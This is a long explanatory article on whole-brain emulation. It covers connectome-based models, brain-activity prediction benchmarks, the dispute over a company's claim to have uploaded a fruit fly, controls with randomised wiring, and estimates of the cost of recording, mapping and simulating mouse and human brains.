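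A connectome helps with this problem because synapse counts give some idea of the relative strength of connections. It helps much less with the neurons' own properties, which may be more important. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a 2025 study, found that in simulations of the lobster-type circuit, changing the synapses disrupted the rhythm less than changing the neurons' electrical properties. If other circuits behave similarly, electron microscopy captures the less important of the two kinds of information.

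### Recording a few neurons as well

In the three-neuron chain, recording B as well would determine p, because p is B divided by A. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied whether this works in larger circuits, where researchers can record only some of the neurons.

The researchers used pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, a "teacher" stood in for a real brain, and a "student" had the same wiring but not the teacher's values for properties such as how easily each neuron becomes active. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest. Some teachers had wiring from real connectomes, including the circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and the one that adult flies use as a compass.

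With the connectome and recordings from only a few neurons, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, but it failed without the connectome. The number of recorded neurons it needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. If the activity of a million neurons mostly follows ten patterns, a small sample may reveal all ten. The theory can also identify which neurons would be most informative to record.

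In an earlier talk, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran reported that a connectome is often not enough to determine a network's activity, even when the task is known. This is consistent with the fly models, which produced three kinds of T4c cell. Lappalainen and colleagues found that the problem is worse when neurons have many connections. They built artificial networks that read handwritten digits, then tried to recover each network's activity from its task and a map of its connections, without the connection strengths. The typical correlation between real and recovered activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. Adding rough estimates of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case.

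These results are encouraging for mapping larger brains, because nobody can record every neuron in a mouse. But in all of these tests the student's equations had the right form and its wiring map was complete. A real brain may use signals that the map doesn't show. Suppose A in the example also sends C a neuropeptide, with strength r, so that C = pqA + rA. Recordings show that when A is at 1, B is at 2 and C is at 6. Then q could be 3 with no peptide signal, or 1 with a peptide signal of 4. Researchers can't tell which is right from these recordings, even though they cover every neuron in the circuit. They could find out by setting B to 1 while A is silent, which would put C at 3 in the first case and at 1 in the second.

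Recording some neurons therefore narrows the possibilities a good deal when the wiring map includes every important route. If the map is missing important routes, researchers also have to stimulate or silence neurons.

### Predicting activity without copying the brain

Another way to predict brain activity is to train a machine learning model on recordings of it, without using the wiring diagram. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a standard test of such predictions in larval zebrafish, the only vertebrates in which researchers can record nearly the whole brain at single-cell resolution.

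The team recorded 71,721 neurons in one six-day-old fish for about two hours. They held its head still while it watched nine kinds of visual display, some of which responded to movements of its tail. The neurons contained a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, and a microscope scanned the whole brain about once every 0.9 seconds. A model is given either the last 4 scans or the last 256 and predicts the next 32, which cover about half a minute of activity. The model is trained on 70% of the recording from each of eight displays, and the ninth is used only for testing.

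The score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual activity:

error = (1/N) Σₙ |predictedₙ − actualₙ|

where N is the number of neurons. The team calculates it separately for each step into the future and averages it over many starting points. They compare each model with simple guesses, such as that every neuron will stay at its recent average. Most of the models they tried beat these guesses, but they left considerable room for improvement. The best overall worked directly on the three-dimensional video of the brain.

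A low error can hide important failures. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 for 31 of 32 steps and 1 for the other. A model that predicts no activity has an average error of 1/32. A model that predicts the burst one step late has an average error of 2/32, because it is wrong at two steps. Real calcium signals fade gradually, so the effect is usually milder, but the score can still favour a model that predicts too little activity over one that captures more of what the brain does. Each scan is also far too slow to show individual spikes.

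The benchmark accepts any kind of model, and Lueckmann and colleagues chose to start with models designed for accuracy rather than resemblance to biology. Some of these predict each neuron's activity only from its own past activity and the display, so no neuron in the model affects any other. Such a model might forecast well, but it couldn't emulate a brain, because neurons in a brain affect one another.

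A model of the mouse visual cortex from the MICrONS project raises the same issue, with much more impressive predictions. MICrONS recorded neural activity in part of a mouse's visual cortex, then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues trained an artificial network on recordings from several mice watching natural videos. The network then predicted how neurons would respond to kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as moving dots and noise patterns. It needed little extra data to adapt to a new mouse. What it had learned about a neuron's responses also helped predict the neuron's anatomical type and some of its connections.

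This is strong evidence that the network captured something general about how the mouse's cortex responds to images. But its internal units don't correspond to the mouse's neurons. It calculates a shared description of the video and the animal's behaviour, and predicts each neuron's response from that description. In the model, the recorded neurons are outputs that don't send signals to one another, so deleting one wouldn't change the predictions for the others, whereas silencing a real neuron can change the activity of its neighbours. By the 2008 definitions, the model simulates the cortex's responses but doesn't emulate the circuit that produces them.

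Models with more biological structure can better predict the effects of changing brain activity. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* reports that such models, fitted to recordings from the cortex, could predict what happens when researchers use light to change the activity of chosen neurons.

The zebrafish may soon provide a clearer measure of how much wiring improves predictions. After the recording, Lueckmann and colleagues imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, and specialists were still correcting the resulting map when the paper appeared. Once the map is complete, modellers will be able to make the same forecasts with the fish's real wiring, with shuffled wiring and with none. If the real wiring gives better predictions, especially for the display that the models have never seen, it must contain useful information that past activity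 doesn't. If it makes no difference, the wiring may matter little over half a minute, or modellers may simply not have found the right values yet for everything the map leaves out.

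## How to tell an emulation from a convincing imitation

A model can predict a brain's activity or produce an animal's behaviour without working the way the brain does. This problem drew wide attention in March 2026, when a company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly and many neuroscientists disagreed.

### Eon's virtual fly

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that hopes to emulate human brains, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops on the way to clean dust off itself, and eats when it arrives. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with 91% "behavior accuracy". Shiu and colleagues had reported the same percentage in 2024, but for a brain model without a body, and mostly for predictions about which neurons matter for feeding and grooming. Eon's technical account, published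 two days after Andregg's announcement, gives no accuracy score for the fly in the video.

That account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a combination of three published models. The brain is the one Shiu and colleagues built from the fly connectome, with simple spiking neurons. The visual system is the motion-vision model by Lappalainen and colleagues. The body, called NeuroMechFly, comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly and has 87 joints, which move in a physics simulator. The models interact in a loop:

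1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and turns it into commands such as "turn" or "groom".
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses.

Most of the chosen neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A fly has more than a thousand of them. Eon uses the oDN1 type for forward speed, the DNa01 and DNa02 types for steering, and a few more for grooming. It uses the motor neuron MN9 for feeding. The model has no nerve cord, so none of these neurons moves a leg directly. They adjust separate controllers that can already make the body walk.

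Accounts differ on what Eon trained. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company joined the pieces with deep reinforcement learning. Eon's post says the body's controllers learned by imitating real flies, and that the team chose the links between brain and body by hand, "somewhat arbitrarily". The post doesn't mention training the brain model.

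Eon acknowledged other limits in the post. The visual activity that fills much of the video is "decorative", because it hardly affects what the fly does. The brain model can't learn and has no hunger, hormones or arousal. It can activate escape neurons, but Eon had not connected them to the body. The company also warned against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

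### What the video can show

The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a simple script that made the fly groom if dusty, eat if touching sugar, and otherwise walk forward would produce much the same video. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from Koene's Carboncopies Foundation, adds that if the body's controller can already produce walking, it will turn even a badly timed signal from the brain into a smooth step. The virtual world may also be so simple that there is only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

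Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Kenneth Hayworth, who works on connectomes and has long advocated preserving brains for later uploading, called the video misleading in a statement on X. He said that researchers still lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and that a true fly upload is probably years to decades away.

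Philip Shiu, who led the work on the 2024 brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg defended the claim by arguing that uploading comes in degrees. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replies that, by that standard, Shiu's brain model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body.

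Turaga's criticism is strongest if Eon trained the links between brain and body. If the team set them by hand, as its post says, a random brain would probably fail at some of the tasks. Shuffling the connection strengths in Shiu's model nearly always stopped sugar from activating MN9, so a fly with a shuffled brain would rarely eat. The comparison with a script is harder to answer, because a script needs no brain model.

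### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington posted a deliberately absurd counterexample, *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a model of the 302 neurons of the worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body. The fly's senses fed into the worm's network, whose settings were fixed, and a separate artificial network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The researchers trained this artificial network with deep reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the leg movements of real flies. The simulated fly learned to walk realistically.

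A little algebra shows why this can happen. Let x be the state of a fly's brain and D a trained network that turns it into leg commands, u = D(x). Now replace the fly's brain with another whose state is z. If z carries the same information about what the body is doing, there is some function k for which x = k(z). A new trained network,

D′(z) = D(k(z))

then gives exactly the same commands as the old one. Nobody has to know k, because training can find a suitable D′ by trial and error. The second brain needs activity varied enough to distinguish the moments when the legs should do different things, but it doesn't have to resemble a fly's.

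The journal eLife published the paper with three reviews, which supported the warning but had reservations about the evidence. Brunton and colleagues asserted that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's. One reviewer replied that they should have tested this, and should also have tried a shuffled worm connectome. Another pointed out that worms crawl with a rhythmic wriggle, so their wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm for walking. A third suspected that the result would be harder to repeat for behaviour such as visual navigation.

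These are good reasons to suspect that the worm's wiring contributed something. But we still can't infer a realistic brain from realistic walking, since neither a worm's rhythm nor random activity is a fly's brain. The third reviewer also asked a harder question. If the team had used a fly's brain and connected the senses properly, could anyone have told from the finished model whether it meant anything?

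### Flies that play computer games

Better maps have since made it possible to connect brain and body less artificially. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. A preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the map as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Because the map includes the nerve cord, researchers can follow a route from the senses to the motor neurons in one animal.

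Within days, programmers were using the map to play computer games. One of them, Alex Wormuth, fed each frame of the shooting game Doom into the model's sensory neurons and translated its activity into game controls. According to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), damage in the game stimulated two dopamine cells, which was supposed to help the fly learn. Another, Jessica Paquette, used the map to control Super Mario 64, where Mario jumped about and kept bumping into walls. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* also mentions versions for Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

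Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not complete the loop from sensing to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on one track and didn't work on others, so it barely used what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's connection strengths by backpropagation. Mineault says the connectome is irrelevant in those cases. He welcomes the public interest but considers a full loop through an intact connectome a problem for researchers.

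### Controls with randomised wiring

Scrambling the wiring while leaving everything else unchanged is the most direct way to find out what the wiring contributes. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, using a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. Their untrained model has 172,433 neurons and uses the settings of Shiu's brain model. One fixed rule turns smells and approaching objects into sensory neuron activity. Another turns leg motor neuron activity into steps and uses certain brain neurons to scale the turns.

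The team ran 20 virtual flies through nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour behind walls.

| Version | Average number of sources reached | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 | 95% |
| Same number and signs of connections for each neuron, but different partners | 5.80 | 18% |
| Measured wiring with the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning, disabled | 3.45 | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 2.20 | 7% |

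They also recorded a fly's leg commands and replayed them with its senses switched off, and the fly reached 2% of the sources. These controls exclude two kinds of imitation. If the rules joining brain and body had mostly produced the behavior, the rewired fly would have succeeded too. If the fly had only been repeating a fixed routine, as the Beat Saber fly largely did, the replay would have worked.

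When researchers train the link between brain and body, they have to retrain it, with the same amount of effort, for each version of the brain with scrambled wiring. A link trained only for the real wiring would probably fail with any other, even if the wiring hardly mattered.

The result of comparing a connectome with a scrambled version can depend heavily on what the scrambling preserves. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) evolved virtual animals whose brains started from either a simplified fly connectome or a scrambled one. After 600 generations, the animals with scrambled brains were better at finding food and surviving. Park traced their advantage to shortcuts. In the simplified connectome, only 0.012% of the output from the smell receptors went directly to descending neurons, but after standard scrambling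 more than 10% did. When Park scrambled only the connections in between, leaving those from the senses and to the motor side intact, the average difference nearly disappeared. Giving the connectome similar shortcuts raised its score substantially.

If a model with the real wiring does worse than one with scrambled wiring, that therefore doesn't prove the real wiring is useless, because the task may reward a shortcut that flies lack. Park's more careful scrambling would also be a harder test for Minnick's fly, because Minnick's rewired version kept the number of connections but not the routes between senses and muscles.

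The easiest control to beat is a random network with only the same number of neurons and connections as the connectome. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) compares a trained, connectome-based controller with such a network. Activity differed clearly between sensory, central and motor neurons in the connectome version but was nearly uniform in the random one. However, a random network differs from a brain in so many ways that the comparison can't show which feature of the wiring caused this result.

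Training can also make models perform equally well despite differences in their internal activity. Flies track their heading with a ring of neurons, around which a patch of activity moves as the fly turns. A pilot study in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) trained 18 models of this circuit to remember a heading. Models with 70% of their connections moved remembered it over 40 time steps as well as models with the real wiring. However, the activity passed a test for a ring shape in all four successfully trained real-wiring models and in none of the 12 scrambled ones. The models were also fragile, since changing every connection strength by 1% in the worst direction raised the typical error from 3 degrees to 21.

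### Perturbations and unseen situations

A perturbation test checks whether a model responds as the real brain does when researchers activate or silence chosen neurons. It is much harder to pass by imitation, because the model needs parts that correspond to the animal's. Nobody could design such a test for the digital sphinx, because silencing a worm neuron has no equivalent in a fly.

Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose role in real flies was already known, and wrote down the pass mark for each beforehand. Seven passed. For example, activating neurons that detect approaching objects made the giant fibre, an escape neuron, fire. But the giant fibre did not activate the motor neuron for jumping, because in real flies that link depends partly on gap junctions, which are electrical connections that the map lacks. When the team added the electrical link by hand, the signal reached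 the motor neuron.

In one of the seven passes, activating the steering neuron DNa02 on one side increased the drive to the legs on that side, which met the criterion. But that extra drive turns the simulated body away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. The simulated fly that reached 95% of the odour sources therefore had at least one steering signal that turned it the wrong way.

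Testing a model in new situations can reveal whether it has learned only the cases in its training data. For a game-playing fly, this could mean a new track or level. For a fly trained to avoid an odour, it could mean a second odour. When Minnick's team trained their unadjusted network to respond less to one odour, its response to a second fell by the same amount, about 18% to 19%, whether or not the two odours had anything in common. A fly with this network might appear to have learned to avoid the first odour, but testing it with the second would show that the learning was not specific. After the team weakened one class of synapse, training reduced the response to the first odour by about a third, and the response to an unrelated odour by only about a quarter as much.

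### Comparing activity inside the brain

The model lost specificity because too many neurons in its mushroom body responded to an odour. In real flies, 5% to 10% of this region's main neurons respond, but in the unadjusted network 68% did, and most kept firing after the odour had gone. Software had also wrongly labelled a neuron as excitatory when it quiets this region in real flies. When the team weakened one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength, the median share of active neurons fell to 6.8%. The team chose that setting to match the known range, so the match is not an independent test of the model. For that, the model would have to predict something else about the fly's activity.

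Researchers usually guard against this by holding back some recordings and testing whether the model can predict them. But a model can pass this test for the wrong reasons. Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022) describes a 2020 study in which Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel, then at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, fitted flexible models to artificial data they had generated from known rules. Some of the models that best predicted new data were the furthest from those rules and had features the original system lacked.

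For example, suppose a circuit spends 99% of its time in ordinary states and 1% in a rare one. Model A is right in the ordinary states but wrong by 1 unit in the rare one. Model B has the correct rule with a slightly wrong strength, so it is wrong by 0.02 units everywhere.

| | Average error on held-back recordings | Error if researchers force the circuit into the rare state |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01 | 1 |
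| Model B | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Model A wins on held-back recordings and fails badly when someone perturbs the circuit.

Genkin and Engel's remedy was to fit models to different samples of the data and keep only the features the models shared, since true features should recur while noise varies. This recovered the correct rules for the artificial data. On real brain recordings, where nobody knows the correct rules, it gave similar models for each sample. That is encouraging, but comparing the models can't reveal an error they all share, such as a missing neuromodulator.

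### The criteria for a minimal emulation

Unlike these tests, Zanichelli and colleagues' criteria for a "minimal brain emulation" mostly specify what a model must contain. The two published versions don't quite agree. The main table in their report requires compartment models, neuromodulators and changing synapses. The summary on the project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, is much less strict. It accepts point neurons, which have no separate dendrites, and doesn't mention neuromodulators. But it defines a whole brain as at least 95% of the neurons, compared with 90% in the report.

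Eon's fly clearly fails the stricter version. It comes closer to the website's.

| Requirement on the website | Eon's fly |
|---|---|
| Nearly all neurons | The 2024 brain model has 127,400 of 139,255, or 91%; Eon gives a figure of about 140,000 for its own |
| Accurate map of synapses | Yes for the brain, but no nerve cord |
| Different cell types | Neurons excite or inhibit, but the 2024 model otherwise gives them all the same electrical properties |
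| At least point neurons | Yes |
| Runs at the timescale of spikes | Yes, though the brain and body exchange signals only every 15 milliseconds |

Giving the cell types different properties would remove the clearest failure. The fly might then qualify under the looser version, even if a script could still produce the same video. Zanichelli and colleagues anticipate this, saying that meeting the minimum does not make an emulation accurate. They treat faithfulness as a separate measure of how well a model's predictions match the animal. They want standard tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled perturbations, as well as predictions of activity.

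The criteria and the tests rule out different kinds of imitation. A black-box network trained on recordings might predict held-back activity very well, but it fails the criteria because it has no map of synapses. Minnick's model has a detailed map of the brain and nerve cord, but tests against real flies showed that its odour response was faulty. A model should meet the criteria and pass the tests before anyone calls it a faithful emulation, and researchers should set the pass marks in advance, as Minnick's team did.

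Who sets the criteria for emulation also matters. Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report with four others, owns shares in Eon, as the report's website discloses. In March, Eon said it was drafting its own framework for grading emulations and uploads, and invited outside comments.

The activity test is hard to run on a whole brain, because nobody has yet recorded nearly all of an animal's neurons at once. Larval zebrafish are the most promising animals for it. Januszewski and Jain report that Google has released a preliminary dataset combining neural activity and wiring from the same fish.

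## Whether mouse and human brains are within reach

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Supercomputers can already run models with as many neurons as a human brain, but researchers have mapped only a small piece of a mouse's brain, and physics may prevent anyone from recording all of a mammal's neurons at once.

### Recording

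To fit and test a model at the level of spikes, researchers would ideally record every spike from every neuron in a living brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in September 2025, nobody had recorded every spike from even 90% of any animal's neurons.

The largest mouse recordings use calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow. They cover up to a million neurons in the upper part of the brain, or 1.4% of all the neurons in the brain, but at only two images a second, far too slow to separate individual spikes. Voltage imaging, which tracks electrical changes directly, has reached 400 images a second in the mouse cortex, but for only about 300 neurons and little more than 20 minutes. Electrodes time spikes precisely but pick up at most a few thousand neurons near the probes.

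One way to compare these methods is to multiply the number of neurons by the number of readings per second, counting no more than 200 readings for each neuron. A complete mouse recording would need

70 million × 200 = 14 billion readings per second

The million-neuron recording provides 2 million, which is 1/7,000 of the number needed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recordings improved about a hundredfold on this measure between 2008 and 2025. At that pace, closing the gap would take about 33 more years.

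Physical limits may keep that pace from continuing. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Recording more neurons at once also makes the signal from each one noisier. Researchers can't yet use this kind of imaging in humans because it requires genetically modified neurons. During brain surgery, they have used a dense electrode probe to record about 100 human neurons at once, or one in every 860 million.

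Builders of a mouse or human emulation would therefore have to infer what most neurons do from their structure. There is some evidence that this can work. In a 2021 study cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope. They found that a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength. But a model also needs each neuron's own electrical properties and the rules by which its synapses change, which builders can't infer from synapse size alone.

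### Mapping

Researchers can take as long as they like to map a dead brain, so the main limit is cost. After adjusting for inflation, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100. At $100 a neuron, the totals would be:

- mouse: 70 million × $100 = $7 billion
- human: 86 billion × $100 = $8.6 trillion

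To map a human brain for $10 billion, researchers would have to bring the cost down to about 12 cents a neuron.

The zebrafish price is probably too low for many mammalian neurons, which are larger and have more complicated branches. It takes about 40 hours to correct the software's tracing of one mouse pyramidal cell's axon near the cell body. That costs $400 at $10 an hour, and a tracing service might charge $500 to $1,000. At the service's price, correcting every neuron in a mouse brain would cost $35 billion to $70 billion. But pyramidal cells are among the hardest to trace, and about 52 million of the mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are much smaller. Another estimate in the same report puts the correction work for a whole mouse brain at upwards of $1 billion, or about $14 a neuron. So the cost of even a mouse connectome is uncertain by a factor of more than ten.

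The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail by September 2025 was the MICrONS project's cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses but is only about 0.2% of the brain. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected about 1,700 of its axons. The largest human sample is about the same size, a millionth of a human brain by Jain and Lichtman's estimate. In its first release, 104 of about 16,000 cells were fully corrected.

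Projects now under way aim to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. One plans to use two electron microscopes, each with 91 beams, over five years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. The human brain has about 2,700 times the volume, so imaging one in five years at the same rate would take more than 100,000 microscopes.

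Storage is a smaller problem. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. With two bytes per voxel, the raw images would take up:

- mouse: 500 mm³ × 10¹⁵ × 2 bytes = 10¹⁸ bytes, or 1 exabyte
- human: 1.2 million mm³ × 10¹⁵ × 2 bytes = 2.4 × 10²¹ bytes, or 2.4 zettabytes

The human figure is about 15% of the world's estimated digital storage capacity in 2025. However, one compression method shrinks such images up to 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace. At that maximum, the mouse's data would shrink to about 8 petabytes, which many data centres could hold. The human's would shrink to about 19 exabytes, and storing it would still be a very large project.

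### How AI lowers the cost of mapping

AI does most of the processing that turns microscope images into a finished map. Software first lines up neighbouring slices, because a small misalignment can make it lose track of a thin axon. A neural network trained on human-labelled examples then groups voxels into cells. It can mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge parts of different neurons. People find and fix these errors, and can use the corrections to train the next version of the software.

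Automatic tracing has already saved much labour. In an early map of the fly brain, tracing a neuron by hand took 11.2 hours on average. With automatic tracing, people later needed 19 minutes to correct each neuron, about a 35-fold reduction. A newer system called PATHFINDER assembles many possible neurons from the traced pieces, and a second network identifies those with plausible shapes. On high-quality images, it increased the rate of correction 84-fold.

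The total cost falls by less than that, because AI doesn't make the imaging cheaper. Let C be the present cost per neuron, p the share of it that goes on correction and s the factor by which AI speeds correction up. The new cost is

C × (1 − p + p/s)

Correction has accounted for more than 95% of project costs for mouse tissue. With C at $100, p at 0.95 and s at 84, the new cost is about $6 a neuron, or $430 million for a mouse and $530 billion for a human. If correction were free, the remaining $5 a neuron would still total $350 million for a mouse and $430 billion for a human. These figures are rough, since the $100 comes from fish and the 95% from mice. They suggest that better AI could bring a mouse connectome within the budget of a large scientific project, but that a human one also needs much cheaper imaging.

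Expansion microscopy may make imaging cheaper. Researchers swell the tissue with a gel until an ordinary light microscope can show its synapses. The method can also identify molecules in the tissue, which electron microscopes mostly can't do. One team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 330 years for a mouse brain and 890,000 years for a human one. Light microscopes are much easier to buy in large numbers than electron microscopes. Faster light microscopes exist, but their resolution isn't yet fine enough to trace every neuron.

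The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to reduce the need for correction in another way. It makes neurons produce different combinations of 18 proteins, so that software can match separated pieces of the same cell. In a small block of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with this method than with single-colour labelling. To use the method on a whole brain, researchers would have to get the genes for these proteins into nearly every neuron, which nobody can do yet.

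### Computing

Nobody knows how much computing power an emulation needs, because nobody knows how much detail it must include. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ calculations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues narrow the range by considering only two fairly simple kinds of model, one with point neurons and one with five compartments per neuron. For a mouse, they estimate 0.3 million to 4 million calculations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each neuron. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives:

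| Brain | Calculations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 21 trillion to 280 trillion | 1.05 to 2.1 terabytes |
| Human, at the same rate per neuron | 26 quadrillion to 344 quadrillion | 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes |

Human neurons may not need the same resources as mouse neurons, but a separate calculation gives a similar amount of memory. A human brain has an estimated 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, and storing one four-byte number for each would take 0.4 to 4 petabytes.

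Memory is a tighter limit than speed. A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent Nvidia AI chip, is fast enough to run a mouse brain model, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need four to eight chips. A human brain model would need about 4,500 to 9,000. El Capitan, a US supercomputer, performs 1.74 quintillion calculations per second and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. By the larger estimate, a human brain model would use about 20% of its speed and 48% of its memory.

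Once a model is spread over many chips, the links between them become a bottleneck too. Neurons send many tiny messages to distant places, while computer networks work best with large ones. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured an average message of 357 bytes in a human-scale simulation. Sent separately, messages that small would use only about 4.4% of the capacity of a link designed for 8-kilobyte packets. The problem is getting worse because chips are improving faster than links. Every two years, peak calculating speed has tripled while link speed has grown by a factor of 1.4, which over ten years amounts to a 243-fold gain in calculation but only a fivefold gain in communication.

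Both kinds of model behind these estimates leave out neuromodulators, glial cells and lasting changes in synapses. Some researchers think a neuron may need hundreds of compartments, which would multiply the computing required. The estimates also cover only running a finished model, and fitting it to data could take far more computing. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a five-compartment human model to need a cluster close to the scale of Colossus, which the AI company xAI built with 100,000 chips.

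### The largest simulations so far

Several teams have nonetheless run models on this scale. None had a connectome, so they generated the connections between individual neurons from cruder measurements or at random.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Based on measurements | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Cell types and the pathways between regions | Which neuron connects to which |
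| Human cerebellum, K computer, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Cell densities and the thickness of layers | Connections drawn from statistical rules |
| Human brain, Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Brain scans of tissue density and pathways | Individual connections, and the number per neuron |
| Human brain, LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Brain scans, including scans of pathways | Individual synapses, generated by a formula |
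| Cortex-sized network, planned for JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Overall size and typical firing rates | All of the wiring, which is random |

The mouse model is the most detailed of these. It covers 86 regions of the cortex and represents the branches of each neuron, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). On Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, it took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle, who helped lead the project, told GeekWire that the model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed input from the senses, and that adding them would require much more data than anyone has. The model also covers only the cortex, which contains about an eighth of a mouse's neurons.

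The Fudan model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a brain, depending on how often its neurons fired. Its cortex has about 1,000 synapses per neuron, whereas the real cortex has about 10,000, based on Zanichelli and colleagues' figures of 164 trillion synapses and 16 billion neurons. The Fudan team adjusted the model until its activity resembled brain scans of people looking at pictures, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But the scans divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, each containing almost two million neurons on average. Very different patterns of spikes could produce the same scan, so the match is very weak evidence that individual neurons behave correctly.

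Feng and colleagues fitted 100 trillion synapses into the Chinese supercomputer LineShine by using a formula to regenerate synapses when the simulation needs them, instead of storing them all. This works because the wiring was artificial. A real brain's synapses reflect what the animal has learned, so a measured connectome would have to be stored. The simulation sustained 24.4 quadrillion calculations per second, roughly 1% of the processors' combined peak of about 2.2 quintillion. That fits the view that moving data is harder than calculating.

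The plans for brain simulation on JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, rest partly on extrapolation. Futurism reported that a team at the Jülich Research Centre had shown that a network the size of the human cortex could run on it. The technical paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), describes tests on up to 1,024 chips of an Italian machine. At 225,000 neurons per chip, the largest network had about 230 million neurons, and the one planned for JUPITER is 87 times larger. For networks bigger than those it tested in full, the team ran four processes, each of which built its share of the wiring as if the rest of the network existed, and measured the time and memory this took. The team did not simulate activity in those networks, so the method can show whether a network will fit in memory but not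 how fast it will run.

These projects are useful tests of computers and software. They show that a shortage of computing power is no longer the main reason nobody has emulated a mouse brain.

### Forecasts

In May 2026 an Allen Institute article said that scientists expected full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains between 2029 and 2034, and a human emulation probably in a few decades. The 2025 report similarly says that animals with fewer than a million neurons could be emulated within the decade. This agreement is not independent support, because Arkhipov co-wrote the report.

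Hayworth is more cautious and thinks even a true fly upload could take decades. Zador and colleagues expect a human model in about twenty years, but it would be a coarse one that might not count as an emulation. Markram's failed promise of 2009 is another reason for caution.

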